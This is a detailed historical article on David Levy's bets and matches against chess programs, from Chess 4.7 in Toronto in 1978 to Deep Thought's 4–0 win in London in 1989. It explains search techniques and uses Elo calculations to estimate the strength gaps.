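# David Levy's renewed challenge to chess programs, the Omni prize, and Deep Thought's win in 1989

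## The 1968 bet and how Levy won it

David Levy, born in London in 1945, is a chess player and writer whom chess programmers spent twenty-one years trying to beat. In August 1968 he bet that no computer program would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. He then won a second bet, this one for five years. After that, he and the American magazine Omni offered $5,000 to whoever first produced a program that could beat him in a match. The makers of Deep Thought, a chess machine from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, won the prize in London in December 1989, when their machine beat Levy four games to none.

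Levy was a strong player but well below the world's best. He won the Scottish championship in 1968 and a year later became an International Master (IM), the world chess federation's second-highest title, below grandmaster. In 1968 he was a programming assistant at Glasgow University and had begun to read about computer chess. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, invited him to a summer workshop there. At a party Michie held one evening, John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked Levy for a game.

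Levy won it. As he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), McCarthy answered that within ten years there would be a program that could beat him. Levy thought this was nonsense, having easily beaten a program a few weeks earlier that Alan Kotok wrote in the early 1960s. He proposed a bet, and when McCarthy asked how much, he picked an arbitrary figure of £500. His salary was £895 a year. McCarthy called across to Michie, who was sitting on the floor, and Michie asked for half of the bet. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, give the same account, including the detail that Michie was on the floor.

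J. R. Douglas, one of the people who brought the computer to the deciding match, gave an early, grander account of the bet in Byte's *Life with Your Computer* (1978). He wrote that McCarthy and Michie had forecast a computer world champion within ten years, and that Levy had staked £1,250 against them. Levy's version is better because he was in the room and has stuck to the more modest claim. The bet only later grew to £1,250. The amounts are easy to confuse because the first stake was £500, which by Levy's reckoning was worth about $1,250.

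Allen Newell, another founder of the field, was not one of the people Levy bet against, though some retellings say he was. In a letter of February 1979, reproduced in Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, Levy listed the four people he had bet against, and Newell is not among them. The mix-up may come from Newell and Herbert Simon's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

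The other two on the list joined later. Seymour Papert of MIT heard about the bet at another of Michie's workshops, probably in 1969, and offered to bet on five years rather than ten. Levy said this would be unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet on the ten-year terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, co-author of a chess program called COKO, bet another £250 at one of the American computer chess championships, where Levy was master of ceremonies from 1971. This brought the total to £1,000. Around 1974 Michie telephoned to raise his own share from £250 to £500, making the total £1,250. He added a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program that Michie had written or helped to write.

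Levy and McCarthy shook hands on the bet but never wrote down its terms. Levy recalls that he would win if no program had defeated him by the end of August 1978. Both men understood a defeat to mean losing a match at tournament pace, typically forty moves in two hours. This mattered because a program beat him at blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, before the ten years were up.

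### How a chess program chose a move

That program was called Chess. Larry Atkin and David Slate wrote it at Northwestern University in Illinois, with Keith Gorlen in the early years. By 1978 it had reached version 4.7.

A program of this kind lists the legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on. Programmers measure the depth of a search in plies, where one ply is one move by one side. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, two plies lead to some 1,200 positions, four plies to 1.5 million and six to nearly two billion. The program therefore has to stop searching long before the game is over, and it scores the positions where it stops using a formula called the evaluation function. Most of the score is material (roughly one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook, nine for a queen), with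 small corrections for factors such as king safety and pawn structure.

The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program and that the program will choose its own best move. This gives each legal move in the present position a score that the opponent cannot lower within the depth of the search, and the program plays the move with the highest score. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work. Once a single reply shows that a move is worse than one already examined, the program can skip the other replies to it. In the best case, this lets a program search about twice as deep for the same number of positions.

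Programmers disagreed about which moves a program should examine. A selective program discards implausible moves early, somewhat as a person does, so it can search the rest more deeply, but it may discard the winning move. A brute-force program examines nearly all continuations to a given depth. The program Chess used brute force from version 4.0 on, and other programs also adopted it. According to Marsland and Schaeffer (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, Cray Blitz, which Levy was to meet in 1984, started out selective, but the time it saved was often not worth the risk. They also describe the deep-searching Belle's win over Chaos in the play-off for the 1980 computer world championship as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. Researchers in artificial intelligence had been slow to accept that conclusion.

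In a 1979 Omni interview, partly reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, Levy estimated that the top programs examined up to two million positions for each move and a chess master perhaps fifty. Such a search protects a program from short-range mistakes. Müller and Schaeffer (2018) point out in *Man Versus Machine* that a program that searches eight plies will not make a blunder that the opponent can expose within four moves a side.

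A program of the time could not calculate beyond that depth, which led to a kind of mistake called the horizon effect. In Levy's example, a program can search four moves ahead and is bound to lose a knight within them. It finds that giving up a pawn delays the loss to the fifth move. Because the search no longer reaches the knight's capture, the line with the pawn sacrifice gets the better score and the program plays it. A move later the pawn is gone and the knight is in danger again, and the program may give up something else for another short delay.

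### Toronto, 1978

The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that no program was good enough to make a formal challenge worth his while until 1977. By then Chess 4.5 had won the class B section of a human tournament in California, and its successor had won the Minnesota Open outright. Levy played two-game matches against several of the leading programs in 1977 and 1978, and won the first game every time. Against Chess 4.5 in Pittsburgh, in April 1977, he chose an inferior opening move so that the program would run out of stored opening theory. He had often seen it exchange a pair of knights in a position where strong players know not to, and he expected it to do so next. It made the exchange, and he got the position he wanted.

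The deciding match, planned for six games, began on 26 August 1978 at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. Levy sat in a dinner jacket in a soundproof glass booth, next to three bowling lanes and a fencing display. Chess 4.7 ran in Minnesota on a Control Data Cyber 176, a very powerful computer for its time, and telephone lines carried the moves. Levy had bet only that no program would beat him, so he needed just three points, enough for a 3–3 tie, to win the money.

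Levy planned to check for short tactical tricks and otherwise make quiet moves whose purpose would appear only much later, an early form of what he came to call his do-nothing strategy. In the first game he took this too far. On its eleventh move the program advanced a knight into Levy's half of the board, with no definite plan, according to its operators. Levy spent more than eight minutes on his reply, a small pawn move. The program kept calculating during that time and found that it could sacrifice the knight for a pawn. The sequence from the sacrifice to Levy's last recapture took twelve plies and left the program with a rook and two pawns for a bishop and a knight, with Levy's king in the open. Levy said afterwards that he would have resigned immediately against a human master. He played on because he trusted himself to outmanoeuvre the machine in the endgame, and he saved a draw.

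He won the next two games quietly. Leading 2½–½, he took a chance in the fourth by playing the Greco Counter-Gambit, also called the Latvian Gambit, a wild and rather unsound opening for Black. Levy, Slate and the Control Data people had gone out to Yonge Street each night to play chess with Josef Smolij, a local speed-chess king who taught the opening as his "Smash-Crash" Gambit at fifty cents a lesson. A few hours before the game, Levy decided to try it to see what would happen if he met the program in sharp tactical play. The program got a pawn ahead, beat off his attack, found a bishop check that the masters in the audience had missed, and won in 56 moves. Smolij complained that the gambit was meant for use against people. Douglas called the game the first computer victory over a master in tournament play.

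Levy went back to quiet play and won the fifth game. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* preserves the moves of all five:

| Game | White | Length in moves | Result | Score, Levy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levy | 64 | Draw | ½–½ |
| 2 | Chess 4.7 | 37 | Levy won | 1½–½ |
| 3 | Levy | 42 | Levy won | 2½–½ |
| 4 | Chess 4.7 | 56 | Chess 4.7 won | 2½–1½ |
| 5 | Levy | 43 | Levy won | 3½–1½ |

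So the score was 3½–1½. Douglas reported the same figure in December 1978, and Levy confirmed it in 2005. Some reference works give 4½–1½, which would require a sixth game that Levy won. He and the program never played one, because his 3½ points had already won him the six-game match. Most likely someone credited him with the unplayed game, or assumed that all six games had been played. Accounts with the higher score also tend to put the draw in game two, which Levy won, according to the record.

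The third game took place on 2 September, so if Levy remembers the date of the handshake correctly, the ten years ran out during the match, though nobody seems to have minded.

Michie, McCarthy and Papert paid promptly, which gave Levy £1,000 of the £1,250. Kozdrowicki did not pay, and by February 1979 Levy had given up on telephone calls and letters and named him in the newsletter of the International Computer Chess Association.

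### How much stronger Levy was

Chess players measure a gap in strength with Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating means little by itself. The difference between two players' ratings gives the score to expect between them, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating lead. With no lead the formula gives 0.5, and with a lead of 200 points about 0.76. It also runs backwards, from a result to a gap. Levy scored 3½ out of 5, or 70 per cent, and d = 400 × log₁₀(0.70/0.30), which comes to about 147 points. (The mistaken 4½–1½ would give 191.)

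Levy thought the program was at least 200 rating points weaker than he was. He told the Computer History Museum that without the gamble in the fourth game he could probably have won by 3½–½, a score of 87.5 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of 338 rating points. But he was lucky to survive the first game. Had he lost it and the other results stayed the same, the score would have been 3–2, which corresponds to a gap of only 70. In a five-game match, one game can change the estimated gap by well over a hundred rating points. A true gap of 200 predicts a score of 3.8 out of 5, so the result is no evidence against Levy's estimate.

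The published ratings suggest a much wider gap, but they were on two different scales. Levy had about 2360 on the list of FIDE, the world federation. He reckoned that US Chess Federation (USCF) ratings ran some 150 points higher for the same strength, which would make him about 2510 there. Byte gave Chess 4.7 a rating of 2030 after 31 tournament games, presumably on the USCF scale. If so, Levy was about 480 points ahead, and a player with that lead should score 94 per cent, or 4.7 points out of 5.

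Chess 4.7 scored a point and a half, when a program with its rating would have been expected to score about a third of a point. Its performance rating, the rating at which this result would have been expected, was about 2360 on the American scale. Either the program had improved well beyond its published rating, or the Smash-Crash Gambit made it look stronger than it was. Levy leaned towards the second explanation, saying that "as long as I was careful, it had no chance."

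## The second bet, the Omni prize and the 1984 match

In August 1977, with a year of his first bet still to run, Levy was the announcer at a computer tournament and watched Chess 4.6 beat its rivals. "I'd need odds the next time," he said, according to Sports Illustrated's *lets go big beige machine* (1977). Early in 1979, as he remembers it, Dan McCracken, a computer scientist known for his many books on the programming language FORTRAN, said to him something like "you wouldn't make another bet now, would you?" Levy answered that he thought he was good for another five years, and they bet $1,000 on it, apparently without odds.

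Levy told the Computer History Museum little else about the terms. Presumably the condition was the same as in 1968. He was unsure of the month, but if he is right that the bet began in early 1979, the five years ended in early 1984.

The second bet was a new one with a new opponent, McCracken, who had no part in the first. Levy mentions none of the first bet's four takers in connection with the second. Even so, the second bet is often described as an extension of the first. Jeff Sahaida, archivist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, writes in LLNL's history of the Cray Blitz program that Levy extended the old wager by five years, and declined to extend it by ten because he saw how fast the programs were improving. World of Spectrum's *Chessboard Champ*, a magazine note from soon after 1983, also says the old bet was extended.

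### Hamburg and Detroit, 1979

Levy played two public games against the Northwestern program that year. The first, on 7 February, was against version 4.8 in Hamburg for German television. The game, recorded on the Chessprogramming wiki, was very different from his quiet wins in Toronto. Levy opened with the King's Gambit and let the program take a knight on the fifth move in return for an attack. By move 17 each side had captured a rook in the other's corner. After 89 moves Levy had a queen against a single pawn, but the pawn was one step from promotion and he could not capture it, so the game was drawn by repetition.

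The other game took place in Detroit. Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1979* gives the full score, dated 27 October 1979, the day before the annual North American computer championship opened in the same city. When Monty Newborn interviewed Levy in 2005, Newborn thought the game came before the Toronto match, and Levy was not sure. McCracken, by then president of the Association for Computing Machinery, had suggested the game. Levy played against David Slate and version 4.9 of Slate's program, who chose their moves together.

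Levy, playing Black, gave up a knight on move 17 to open lines towards the white king, won the piece back two moves later, and checkmated on move 50. He calls the game the first example of advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as partners. Garry Kasparov took up the idea about twenty years later. When asked how much two equally strong partners gain by playing together, Levy guessed perhaps 100 rating points and doubted that it was as much as 200. If the program was 200 points below him, as he thought, and the partnership made up 100 of those points, he was still the favourite, with an expected score of 0.64. His win is consistent with those figures, though a single game is poor evidence for them.

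### "Do nothing — but do it very well"

Levy did not follow his own advice in Hamburg. The advice was the do-nothing strategy, and he began each move by checking whether the program could win material, or do something else unpleasant, in a sequence of three, five or perhaps seven moves. If it could, he had to deal with that first. The odd numbers suggest that he counted each side's moves separately, starting and ending with the program's.

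Once he was safe, Levy chose a type of position whose long-term course he knew and made moves that would be useful only much later, if the game went as he expected. No program of the time could search that far ahead. When a program found nothing to win or lose within its search range, it chose its move based on the small corrections in its evaluation function. Many of these moves were harmless, but Levy recalls that every so often the program weakened its position slightly or moved a piece away from an area he meant to enter later.

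In his 1979 Omni interview, which Afflictor excerpts, Levy illustrated this kind of planning with a game by the former world champion Mikhail Tal. Tal's king was in check near the corner. Most players would have moved it into the corner, where it was safer, but Tal moved it towards the centre because he expected an endgame in which he would need it there. He got that endgame and won it by a single move. Levy argued that looking ten or even twenty moves ahead would not have revealed the reason for the king move.

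His third game in Toronto is a good example of the strategy. Levy, playing White, arranged his pieces as Black does in the Sicilian Defence, his lifelong favourite opening, so he had Black's usual plan with an extra move. That plan is to reach an endgame with a particular pawn formation that favours Black.

On its fifth move the program exchanged knights, the same exchange Levy had counted on in Pittsburgh in 1977, with the colours reversed. The program chose this because its evaluation function penalised the isolated pawn that Levy's recapture left him at the edge of the board. But the recapture also removed his own pawn from the b-file, the second column from the left, so his rooks could use that file.

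On move 12 the program pushed its b-pawn two squares to attack Levy's queen. Levy retreated the queen, and the pawn remained a target on the b-file. On move 14 he moved a rook opposite it. A move later he added his queen to the attack, and the program defended the pawn with a rook, a sensible answer to a threat within its search. Levy then exchanged bishops and queens, doubled his rooks on the b-file and advanced his a-pawn against the b-pawn. The program captured the a-pawn, which opened the file. On move 30, 32 plies after reaching the b-file, Levy's first rook entered Black's half of the board. Levy soon regained his pawn and created a c-pawn that no black pawn could stop. It was one step from becoming a queen when the game ended on move 42.

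The program had answered the direct threats, but on move 12 it could not detect that the b-pawn would be a liability eighteen moves later.

Donald Michie, who lost money to Levy in 1978, later explained the method in an academic paper, which Keene (1989) quotes at length in *Computer slayer*. Michie wrote that Levy called the style "do nothing — but do it very well." Levy aimed for blocked positions with few tactical chances, and sooner or later the machine drifted into a strategically lost position without being able to detect it. Michie thought the style would not work against human masters, presumably because they can see a slow plan coming. He also warned that a stronger player with less experience of computers might be tempted into tactics before the machine had gone wrong, and get lost in the calculations.

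Michie had one piece of evidence that other people could learn the method. Dominic Lawson, a former county player of roughly 2250 strength, had about an hour of instruction from Levy before playing a 30-minute game against Deep Thought. By Michie's account, Lawson's do-nothing play put the machine in extreme danger before he ran short of time and lost. Because the game was fast and Lawson lost, it is better evidence that the weakness remained than that a player could still exploit it.

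### Cray Blitz at Brunel University

When McCracken's five years were up, the strongest challenger was Cray Blitz. Robert Hyatt and Albert Gower of the University of Southern Mississippi had written it, and Harry Nelson, a programmer at Livermore, joined them in 1981 to make it run faster on Cray supercomputers. In October 1983 it won the world computer championship in New York as the only undefeated entrant. Belle, the defending champion, finished in a four-way tie for sixth place.

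Programs had improved considerably since Toronto. Levy (1984) notes in his magazine article *The intelligent gamer* that in September 1983 Belle became the first program to reach the rank of US master, with an American rating of 2203. Belle and Cray Blitz had both beaten players rated above 2300 in tournament games. Levy put Chess 4.7 at about 1850, while Byte had given it 2030 in 1978, so the best programs had gained about 350 points in five years by Levy's figure, or about 170 by Byte's.

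Levy had given up competitive chess against people in 1978. To prepare, he brought in his friend Danny Kopec, another International Master. They developed the do-nothing strategy further and played many fast games, because Levy's tactics had become rusty. He hoped to avoid tactics altogether in the match, but he still needed the practice because missing a short trick could ruin his long-term plan.

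Levy and Cray Blitz played four games on 17 and 18 April 1984, alongside a computer chess conference at Brunel University, on the western edge of London. Levy won 4–0, but the score overstates his advantage because Cray Blitz forfeited the second and third games after hardware failures. In 2005 Levy remembered at most one such forfeit, but Chessprogramming wiki's *Advances in Computer Chess 4* and LLNL both give two.

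Cray Blitz was also short of time. Its computer, a Cray X-MP, was in Mendota Heights, Minnesota, and its three programmers had to relay the moves. Gower sat at the board and typed each of Levy's moves into a terminal. Hyatt, in a separate room, read it over the telephone to Nelson, who was operating the program, and the reply came back the same way. This took about a minute a move, and they also had to correct mistakes and take back moves.

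A lost minute sounds serious, but it probably made little difference. Suppose the players had the usual forty moves in two hours, or three minutes a move. The relay then used up a third of the program's time. With 35 legal moves in a typical position and alpha-beta pruning at its best, each additional ply multiplies the work by the square root of 35, or about 5.9. The depth lost by searching for two minutes instead of three is

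log(3/2) / log(5.9) ≈ 0.23 ply

which is about a quarter of one side's move. That would hardly help against plans that took thirty plies to mature.

Hyatt did not think his team could have won even without the technical problems. If Cray Blitz had won both of the games it lost because of hardware problems, and the other two results had stayed the same, the score would have been 2–2, and a tie was enough for Levy. If Cray Blitz was about as strong as Belle, and Levy still played at his 1978 strength of about 2510 on the American scale, he was also some 300 points ahead and could expect about 3.4 points out of four. Levy's rating is doubtful, though, because he had not played competitively against people for six years.

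Dap Hartmann, who reviewed the conference volume in 1987, thought Levy's strategy was probably the best way to exploit a basic weakness that programs still had. According to LLNL, Levy had lost some individual games to programs since 1978 but never a match. He also won McCracken's $1,000 by beating Cray Blitz.

### The prize

The Omni prize was a separate arrangement. Levy proposed to the magazine that they jointly offer $5,000 to whoever first wrote a program that won a match against him, with $1,000 coming from him and $4,000 from Omni. Omni agreed. The offer had no closing date, and Levy meant it to stand for as long as he lived.

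A program had to win a match to collect, so a tie would not have been enough. Levy does not give a required number of games when he describes the offer. Four or six seems to have been standard, since he agreed to six in Toronto and four at Brunel.

Levy's bet with McCracken had a five-year deadline. Levy would still have won if a program had beaten him a month after it passed, and if one had beaten him in time, the money would have gone to McCracken, who had not written the program. The prize had no deadline, and only the people who built the winning program could collect it. Levy could gain nothing from it except publicity and was likely to lose $1,000 in the end. The prize was a good incentive for programmers but not much of a forecast, because in offering it Levy took no position on when he would lose.

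Levy thought programmers valued him as a target. They had been trying to beat him for years, he said, and it seemed unfair to take that away. The cash was probably not the incentive, since the organisers of the 1983 world championship paid $45,000 in telephone bills alone so that the entrants could reach their computers, nine times what Omni and Levy were offering.

Levy gave that as his reason for setting up the prize after the second bet ended. He did not want to make any more bets, because by 1984 he could see that programs, including Belle, were making serious progress. He turned out to be slightly too cautious, since another five-year bet made after the Brunel match would have expired in the spring of 1989, and he did not lose to Deep Thought until that December.

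It is not certain, though, that the prize came after the Brunel match. The Chessprogramming wiki and LLNL give the same order as Levy, but the wiki cites his oral history and LLNL gives no separate evidence for the date. The main evidence is therefore Levy's recollection in a 2005 interview, in which he first dated the London match to 1991 and then corrected himself to 1989.

Another version places the offer directly after the Toronto match, citing page 30 of *More Chess and Computers*, which Levy and Newborn published in 1980. If that citation is right, the offer cannot date from 1984. Levy's own account also fits the earlier date better. His connection with Omni was Christopher Evans, a consulting editor at the magazine who had interviewed him for a television series before and after the 1978 match. Evans died in October 1979. Levy could still have written to Omni years later, but the approach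 would have been more natural while Evans was there.

The reason Levy gave supports the later date, since it makes most sense if he had just given up betting altogether. The date remains uncertain, though the earlier one is perhaps a little more likely. It matters mostly for the Brunel match. If the offer already stood in April 1984, Hyatt, Gower and Nelson were playing for $5,000 as well as trying to win McCracken's bet for him.

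Whichever date is right, Levy recalls no serious attempt to win the prize until a group at Carnegie Mellon built a chess machine called ChipTest, the forerunner of Deep Thought.

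## Deep Thought's 4–0 win in London, December 1989

ChipTest began with a single chip designed by Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. In June 1985 Hsu concluded that he could fit a move generator, the circuit that lists the legal moves in a position, onto one chip, and he started from the design of Belle's move generator. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recount in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that he spent six months on the design and waited another four for the first working chips. Each chip could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as the 64 chips combined in Hitech, a rival machine at the same university.

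Thomas Anantharaman, another student, had written a toy chess program and connected the chip to it. Murray Campbell, who had once played competitive chess, took on the evaluation function, and Andreas Nowatzyk also joined. They had no budget or faculty supervisor and scrounged parts worth at most $1,000 from other projects. After seven weeks' work, ChipTest scored even at the 1986 North American computer championship. A year later it won every game at the same championship, including one against Cray Blitz. Hsu's adviser then found about $5,000 for a successor, Deep Thought. The basic version had 250 chips on one circuit board, including two chess processors, and a workstation ran the controlling software.

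From August 1988 Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, against about 100,000 for Cray Blitz two years earlier. The builders give no typical search depth, but their figures allow an estimate. With alpha-beta pruning, each additional ply takes about six times as many positions. In three minutes Deep Thought could examine 135 million, so

depth ≈ log(135,000,000) / log(6) ≈ 10.4 plies

The same calculation gives 14.5 plies for the billion-positions-a-second machine they were planning. They expected that machine to reach 14 or 15, so the estimate is probably about right. Before each quiet move, Levy checked sequences of up to seven plies for safety.

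Deep Thought searched some lines much deeper, using a technique called singular extensions. In 1986 Hsu had noticed two programs playing into lines where every move was forced and neither program could search to the end, so it was luck which one came out ahead. His remedy was to search further wherever one reply is much better than all the others. If a bishop is trapped, for example, the defender can delay its loss for a while, but has fewer and fewer good replies, and in the end only one. An ordinary search may stop just before the bishop is lost, whereas singular extensions continue to the capture. In one game the machine announced a mate within 19 moves, or 37 plies.

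Deep Thought's judgement of quiet positions was less remarkable. Its evaluation function had about 120 adjustable parameters, and the builders set most of them automatically, using 900 master games. Nowatzyk's method calculated the weights that best fitted the assumption that the position a grandmaster chose was better than the alternatives. The team considered the result no worse than the hand-tuned functions of Hitech and Cray Blitz, but behind those of the best commercial chess computers. They wrote that Deep Thought "sees far but notices little", which is roughly the kind of opponent Levy's do-nothing strategy was meant for.

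### Larsen and Kasparov

Deep Thought's early results against people were uneven. Berliner (1989), in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, reports that it tied for second in a field of more than 20 masters in May 1988. That August it scored 8½ out of 12 at the US Open. It lost points there because of hardware and software faults, but it beat Igor Ivanov, an International Master whom most people considered as strong as an average grandmaster.

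Deep Thought's breakthrough came in November 1988 at Long Beach, California, where it beat Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster and former contender for the world title, and finished with six wins, a draw and a loss. It tied for first place with the English grandmaster Anthony Miles, who took the full $10,000 first prize because machines could not win money. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Deep Thought*, the machine's performance rating was 2745 and its American rating rose to 2551. Hsu and colleagues put its rating at 2552 in the summer of 1990, in the lower half of the grandmaster range, and its performance in games after August 1988 above 2600. In May 1989 it won the world computer championship, winning all five games.

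Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played two games against Deep Thought in New York on 22 October 1989, seven weeks before the London match. He had studied 50 of its best games, as Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter* (1989) describes. He noticed that it played badly in slow strategic squeezes and unfamiliar openings, according to Keene's column *Deep end*.

Kasparov won both games. In the first, Deep Thought came out of the opening with a fairly good position but no useful plan. Kasparov gradually improved his pieces, and the program's evaluation showed serious trouble only on move 40. The second game was tactical, and Kasparov won the machine's queen on move 18. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Thought 1989* includes both games, with comments by Peter Jansen, a member of the Deep Thought team. The first game is strong evidence that the weakness Levy had exploited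 for years was still there, though Kasparov was a far stronger player than Levy and was in practice.

The machine in New York was an experimental version with six processors that could search more than two million positions a second. By the following February, when Deep Thought played the former champion Anatoly Karpov, the builders had gone back to two processors because of faults in the software for the six- and four-processor versions. The London match took place between those two events. In *Roaring 80s*, a newspaper-style column published ten days after the match, Keene (1989) gives a speed of a million positions a second. That is closer to the speed of the two-processor version than to that of the six-processor one, but it is a round number, and he had also given 750,000 for the machine that played Kasparov.

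It remains uncertain which version faced Levy, though the one with two processors is perhaps the most likely. Searching two million positions a second instead of 750,000 adds about half a ply, and the builders cite a rule of thumb from the 1970s that a ply is worth around 200 rating points. By that rule, the extra processors were worth only roughly 110 points, assuming the software worked.

### Two days at the British Computer Society

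Donald Michie set up the match. In March 1989 Keene expected it to take place in September, the earliest that Deep Thought would be ready, but Levy played on 12 and 13 December, two games a day, in a fifth-floor room at the London offices of the British Computer Society. The match was called the Infolink Challenge and raised money for the Royal London Society for the Blind. Deep Thought stayed in Pittsburgh, and Jansen, a modest player, sat opposite Levy and relayed the moves.

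The time control was almost certainly forty moves in two hours. Jansen posted that in the second game Deep Thought used 113 minutes for its first forty moves and Levy used 116. He also mentions a rate of three minutes a move. The game took nearly four hours and was Levy's second of the day.

Levy was 44 and had not played seriously for more than ten years. Danny Kopec came over to help him prepare, as he had in 1984, but Levy told the Computer History Museum that he was rustier this time. The machine had also changed since the summer. Jansen later told him that the team had added 30 new terms to its evaluation function before the match, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*, which also has the moves:

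| Game | Date | White | Length in moves | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 December | Levy | 36 | Deep Thought |
| 2 | 12 December | Deep Thought | 42 | Deep Thought |
| 3 | 13 December | Levy | 22 | Deep Thought |
| 4 | 13 December | Deep Thought | 34 | Deep Thought |

Levy remembered getting a very good position in the first game, and the moves partly support this. By move 12, with no captures yet made, Deep Thought had advanced all three pawns that normally shelter a castled king and had a knight on the edge of the board. Such pawn advances leave lasting weaknesses, and Levy had won in Toronto by waiting for weaknesses like these to matter.

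This time Levy didn't wait. On move 13 he pushed a pawn in the centre while his king was still uncastled, and Deep Thought replied with a capture that began nine plies of exchanges. During the exchanges Levy's pawn attacked a knight, but the knight moved away and attacked his queen, so he had to use a move to save the queen. When the exchanges ended on move 17, he was a pawn down and could no longer castle, so if he ever had a very good position, it was before move 13. On move 30 Deep Thought captured a rook that had never left its corner.

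### The third game

Levy's second game with White was the shortest of the match. He had a bad cold during a flu epidemic in London, and Jansen thought he was more nervous than before. A television crew was noisily packing up its equipment as Levy considered his sixth move.

Levy could move his king's pawn one square, a quiet move, or two squares (6.e4), which invited tactical play. He chose 6.e4 after eleven minutes. Jansen reports that the commentators agreed Levy should have played the quiet move, given his relative weakness in tactics, though most of them, including Kopec and the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman, would happily have played 6.e4 themselves.

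Deep Thought attacked Levy's bishop with a pawn. Levy pushed his king's pawn again to attack a knight, and the knight moved away. He then thought for 19 minutes and played 8.Nc4, which let Deep Thought take the bishop. He wanted to attack Deep Thought's king, but none of the commentators liked the move. Levy's queen gave check, captured two pawns and drove the king out to c7, where it could no longer castle. He had given up a bishop for two pawns, and the program's evaluation put him only about one pawn behind.

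Levy thought at length again, for 17 minutes, before playing 14.exd6+. After Deep Thought recaptured, no pawns remained on the e-file, the column where Levy's king stood. His next move lost another pawn. Jansen thought White could perhaps have fought on by castling on move 17. Levy instead moved a knight to d4, which Jansen called a hallucination, and Deep Thought's queen gave check down the open file. Levy blocked the check with his remaining bishop, which then could not move without exposing the king.

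Deep Thought's knights attacked Levy's queen on moves 20 and 21. On move 22 the queen took a pawn on d5, and a knight moved to f4, attacking both the queen and the bishop. This also opened a diagonal along which the queen could capture a rook on g8. If Levy had taken it, the other knight would have given check on f3, reopening the e-file and forcing mate in at most four moves. Levy resigned instead. (Jansen's post puts the possible rook capture on h8, which must be a slip.)

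Levy had two pawns for a knight, so by the usual count he was still only about one pawn behind. But his king was stuck in the middle of the board, and Jansen marks the two moves he had thought about longest as mistakes. He had not played serious chess for more than ten years, and he was trying to out-calculate a machine that searched every line ten plies deep.

### Doing nothing with Black

Playing Black, Levy followed his own advice more closely. In the second game he locked the centre with pawns, and the players did not exchange a piece until move 23. This worked for a while. Deep Thought sent its queen into his half of the board, though the grandmasters following the game thought it should have attacked his king, and Levy came close to trapping the queen.

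By move 29 Levy had used 107 of his 120 minutes, and he played the next eight moves in about two minutes. On the first, he exchanged his bishop for a knight on f6, which let a white pawn settle there, close to his king. The grandmasters preferred a king move, though Deep Thought's search rated the exchange as forced. On moves 36 and 37 Levy sent a knight to the far side of the board to win a pawn. Deep Thought, which had found a mate in twelve, replied by bringing its knight towards his king.

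Mate in twelve is 23 plies, more than twice the estimated depth of the ordinary search. But each knight check left Levy's king only one legal square, and singular extensions followed forced lines like these. Jansen expected the machine to find a shorter mate, so he did not announce this one, and Levy resigned four moves later. Speelman had spotted the knight move before Deep Thought played it. Afterwards he was rather depressed that calculation alone could produce something so beautiful.

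The fourth game is the clearest case of quiet play failing. After 19 moves, all of Levy's pieces and pawns stood on the three ranks nearest him. Deep Thought then pushed a pawn, attacking a knight, which moved to the edge of the board. A second pawn drove back his other knight, and a third attacked the one on the edge, which had no safe square. Deep Thought captured it on move 24, eight plies after the first push, and Levy got only one pawn in return. He resigned ten moves later.

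In 1978 such a set-up might well have left the program moving its pieces aimlessly. Deep Thought could start from an equally quiet position and make threats, because its search was deep enough to see how to win the knight. A defender who makes no threats also gives the attacker time to prepare. Levy explained his loss by saying that the program "could just see too much", even when he had a good position. The wiki's summary of his match report, *The End of an Era* (1990), gives more weight to his lack of practice and his blunders. Both explanations are probably right, since a deeper search exploits blunders that earlier programs would have missed.

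The win earned Deep Thought's makers the $5,000 Omni prize.

### How much stronger was Deep Thought?

The Elo formula can't convert a perfect score like 4–0 into a rating gap, because no finite lead gives an expected score of 100 per cent. It can still show how unlikely a 4–0 win would be for a given lead. The chance of winning a single game is at most the expected score, since draws also count towards that score. If the four games are independent, the chance of winning all of them is therefore at most the expected score to the fourth power.

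| Deep Thought's rating lead | Expected score per game | Chance of 4–0, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 40 | 0.56 | 10% |
| 90 | 0.63 | 15% |
| 250 | 0.81 | 43% |

The 40-point lead compares Deep Thought's American rating of about 2550 with Levy's estimate of 2510 for himself on that scale in 1978. The 90-point lead uses the machine's performance rating of 2600 instead. The chances given for a 4–0 win are all too high because they ignore draws. If two equal players draw a third of their games, each wins a third, and the chance that a given player wins 4–0 falls from 6 per cent to about 1 per cent.

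A large gap in strength therefore explains the score much better than a small one, but four games are too few to show how large the gap was. Even a player rated 250 points higher would win all four less than half the time. The games were also not fully independent. Levy was out of practice in all of them, and anything that weakens a player throughout a match makes a clean sweep more likely than his average strength would suggest.

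Deep Thought's other results give a little evidence of the rating gap between it and Levy. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 12 points in 14 games (86 per cent) against International Masters under tournament conditions. If those games include the four against Levy, it scored 8 out of 10 against the others, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 240 points. So a gap of around 250 points in London is plausible, even if Levy was no weaker than the other International Masters Deep Thought had played.

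Judging by the ratings, though, Levy would have been only about 40 points behind Deep Thought if he had kept his 1978 strength. If the true gap was 250 points and the machine's rating was accurate, Levy's decline accounted for more than 200 of them.

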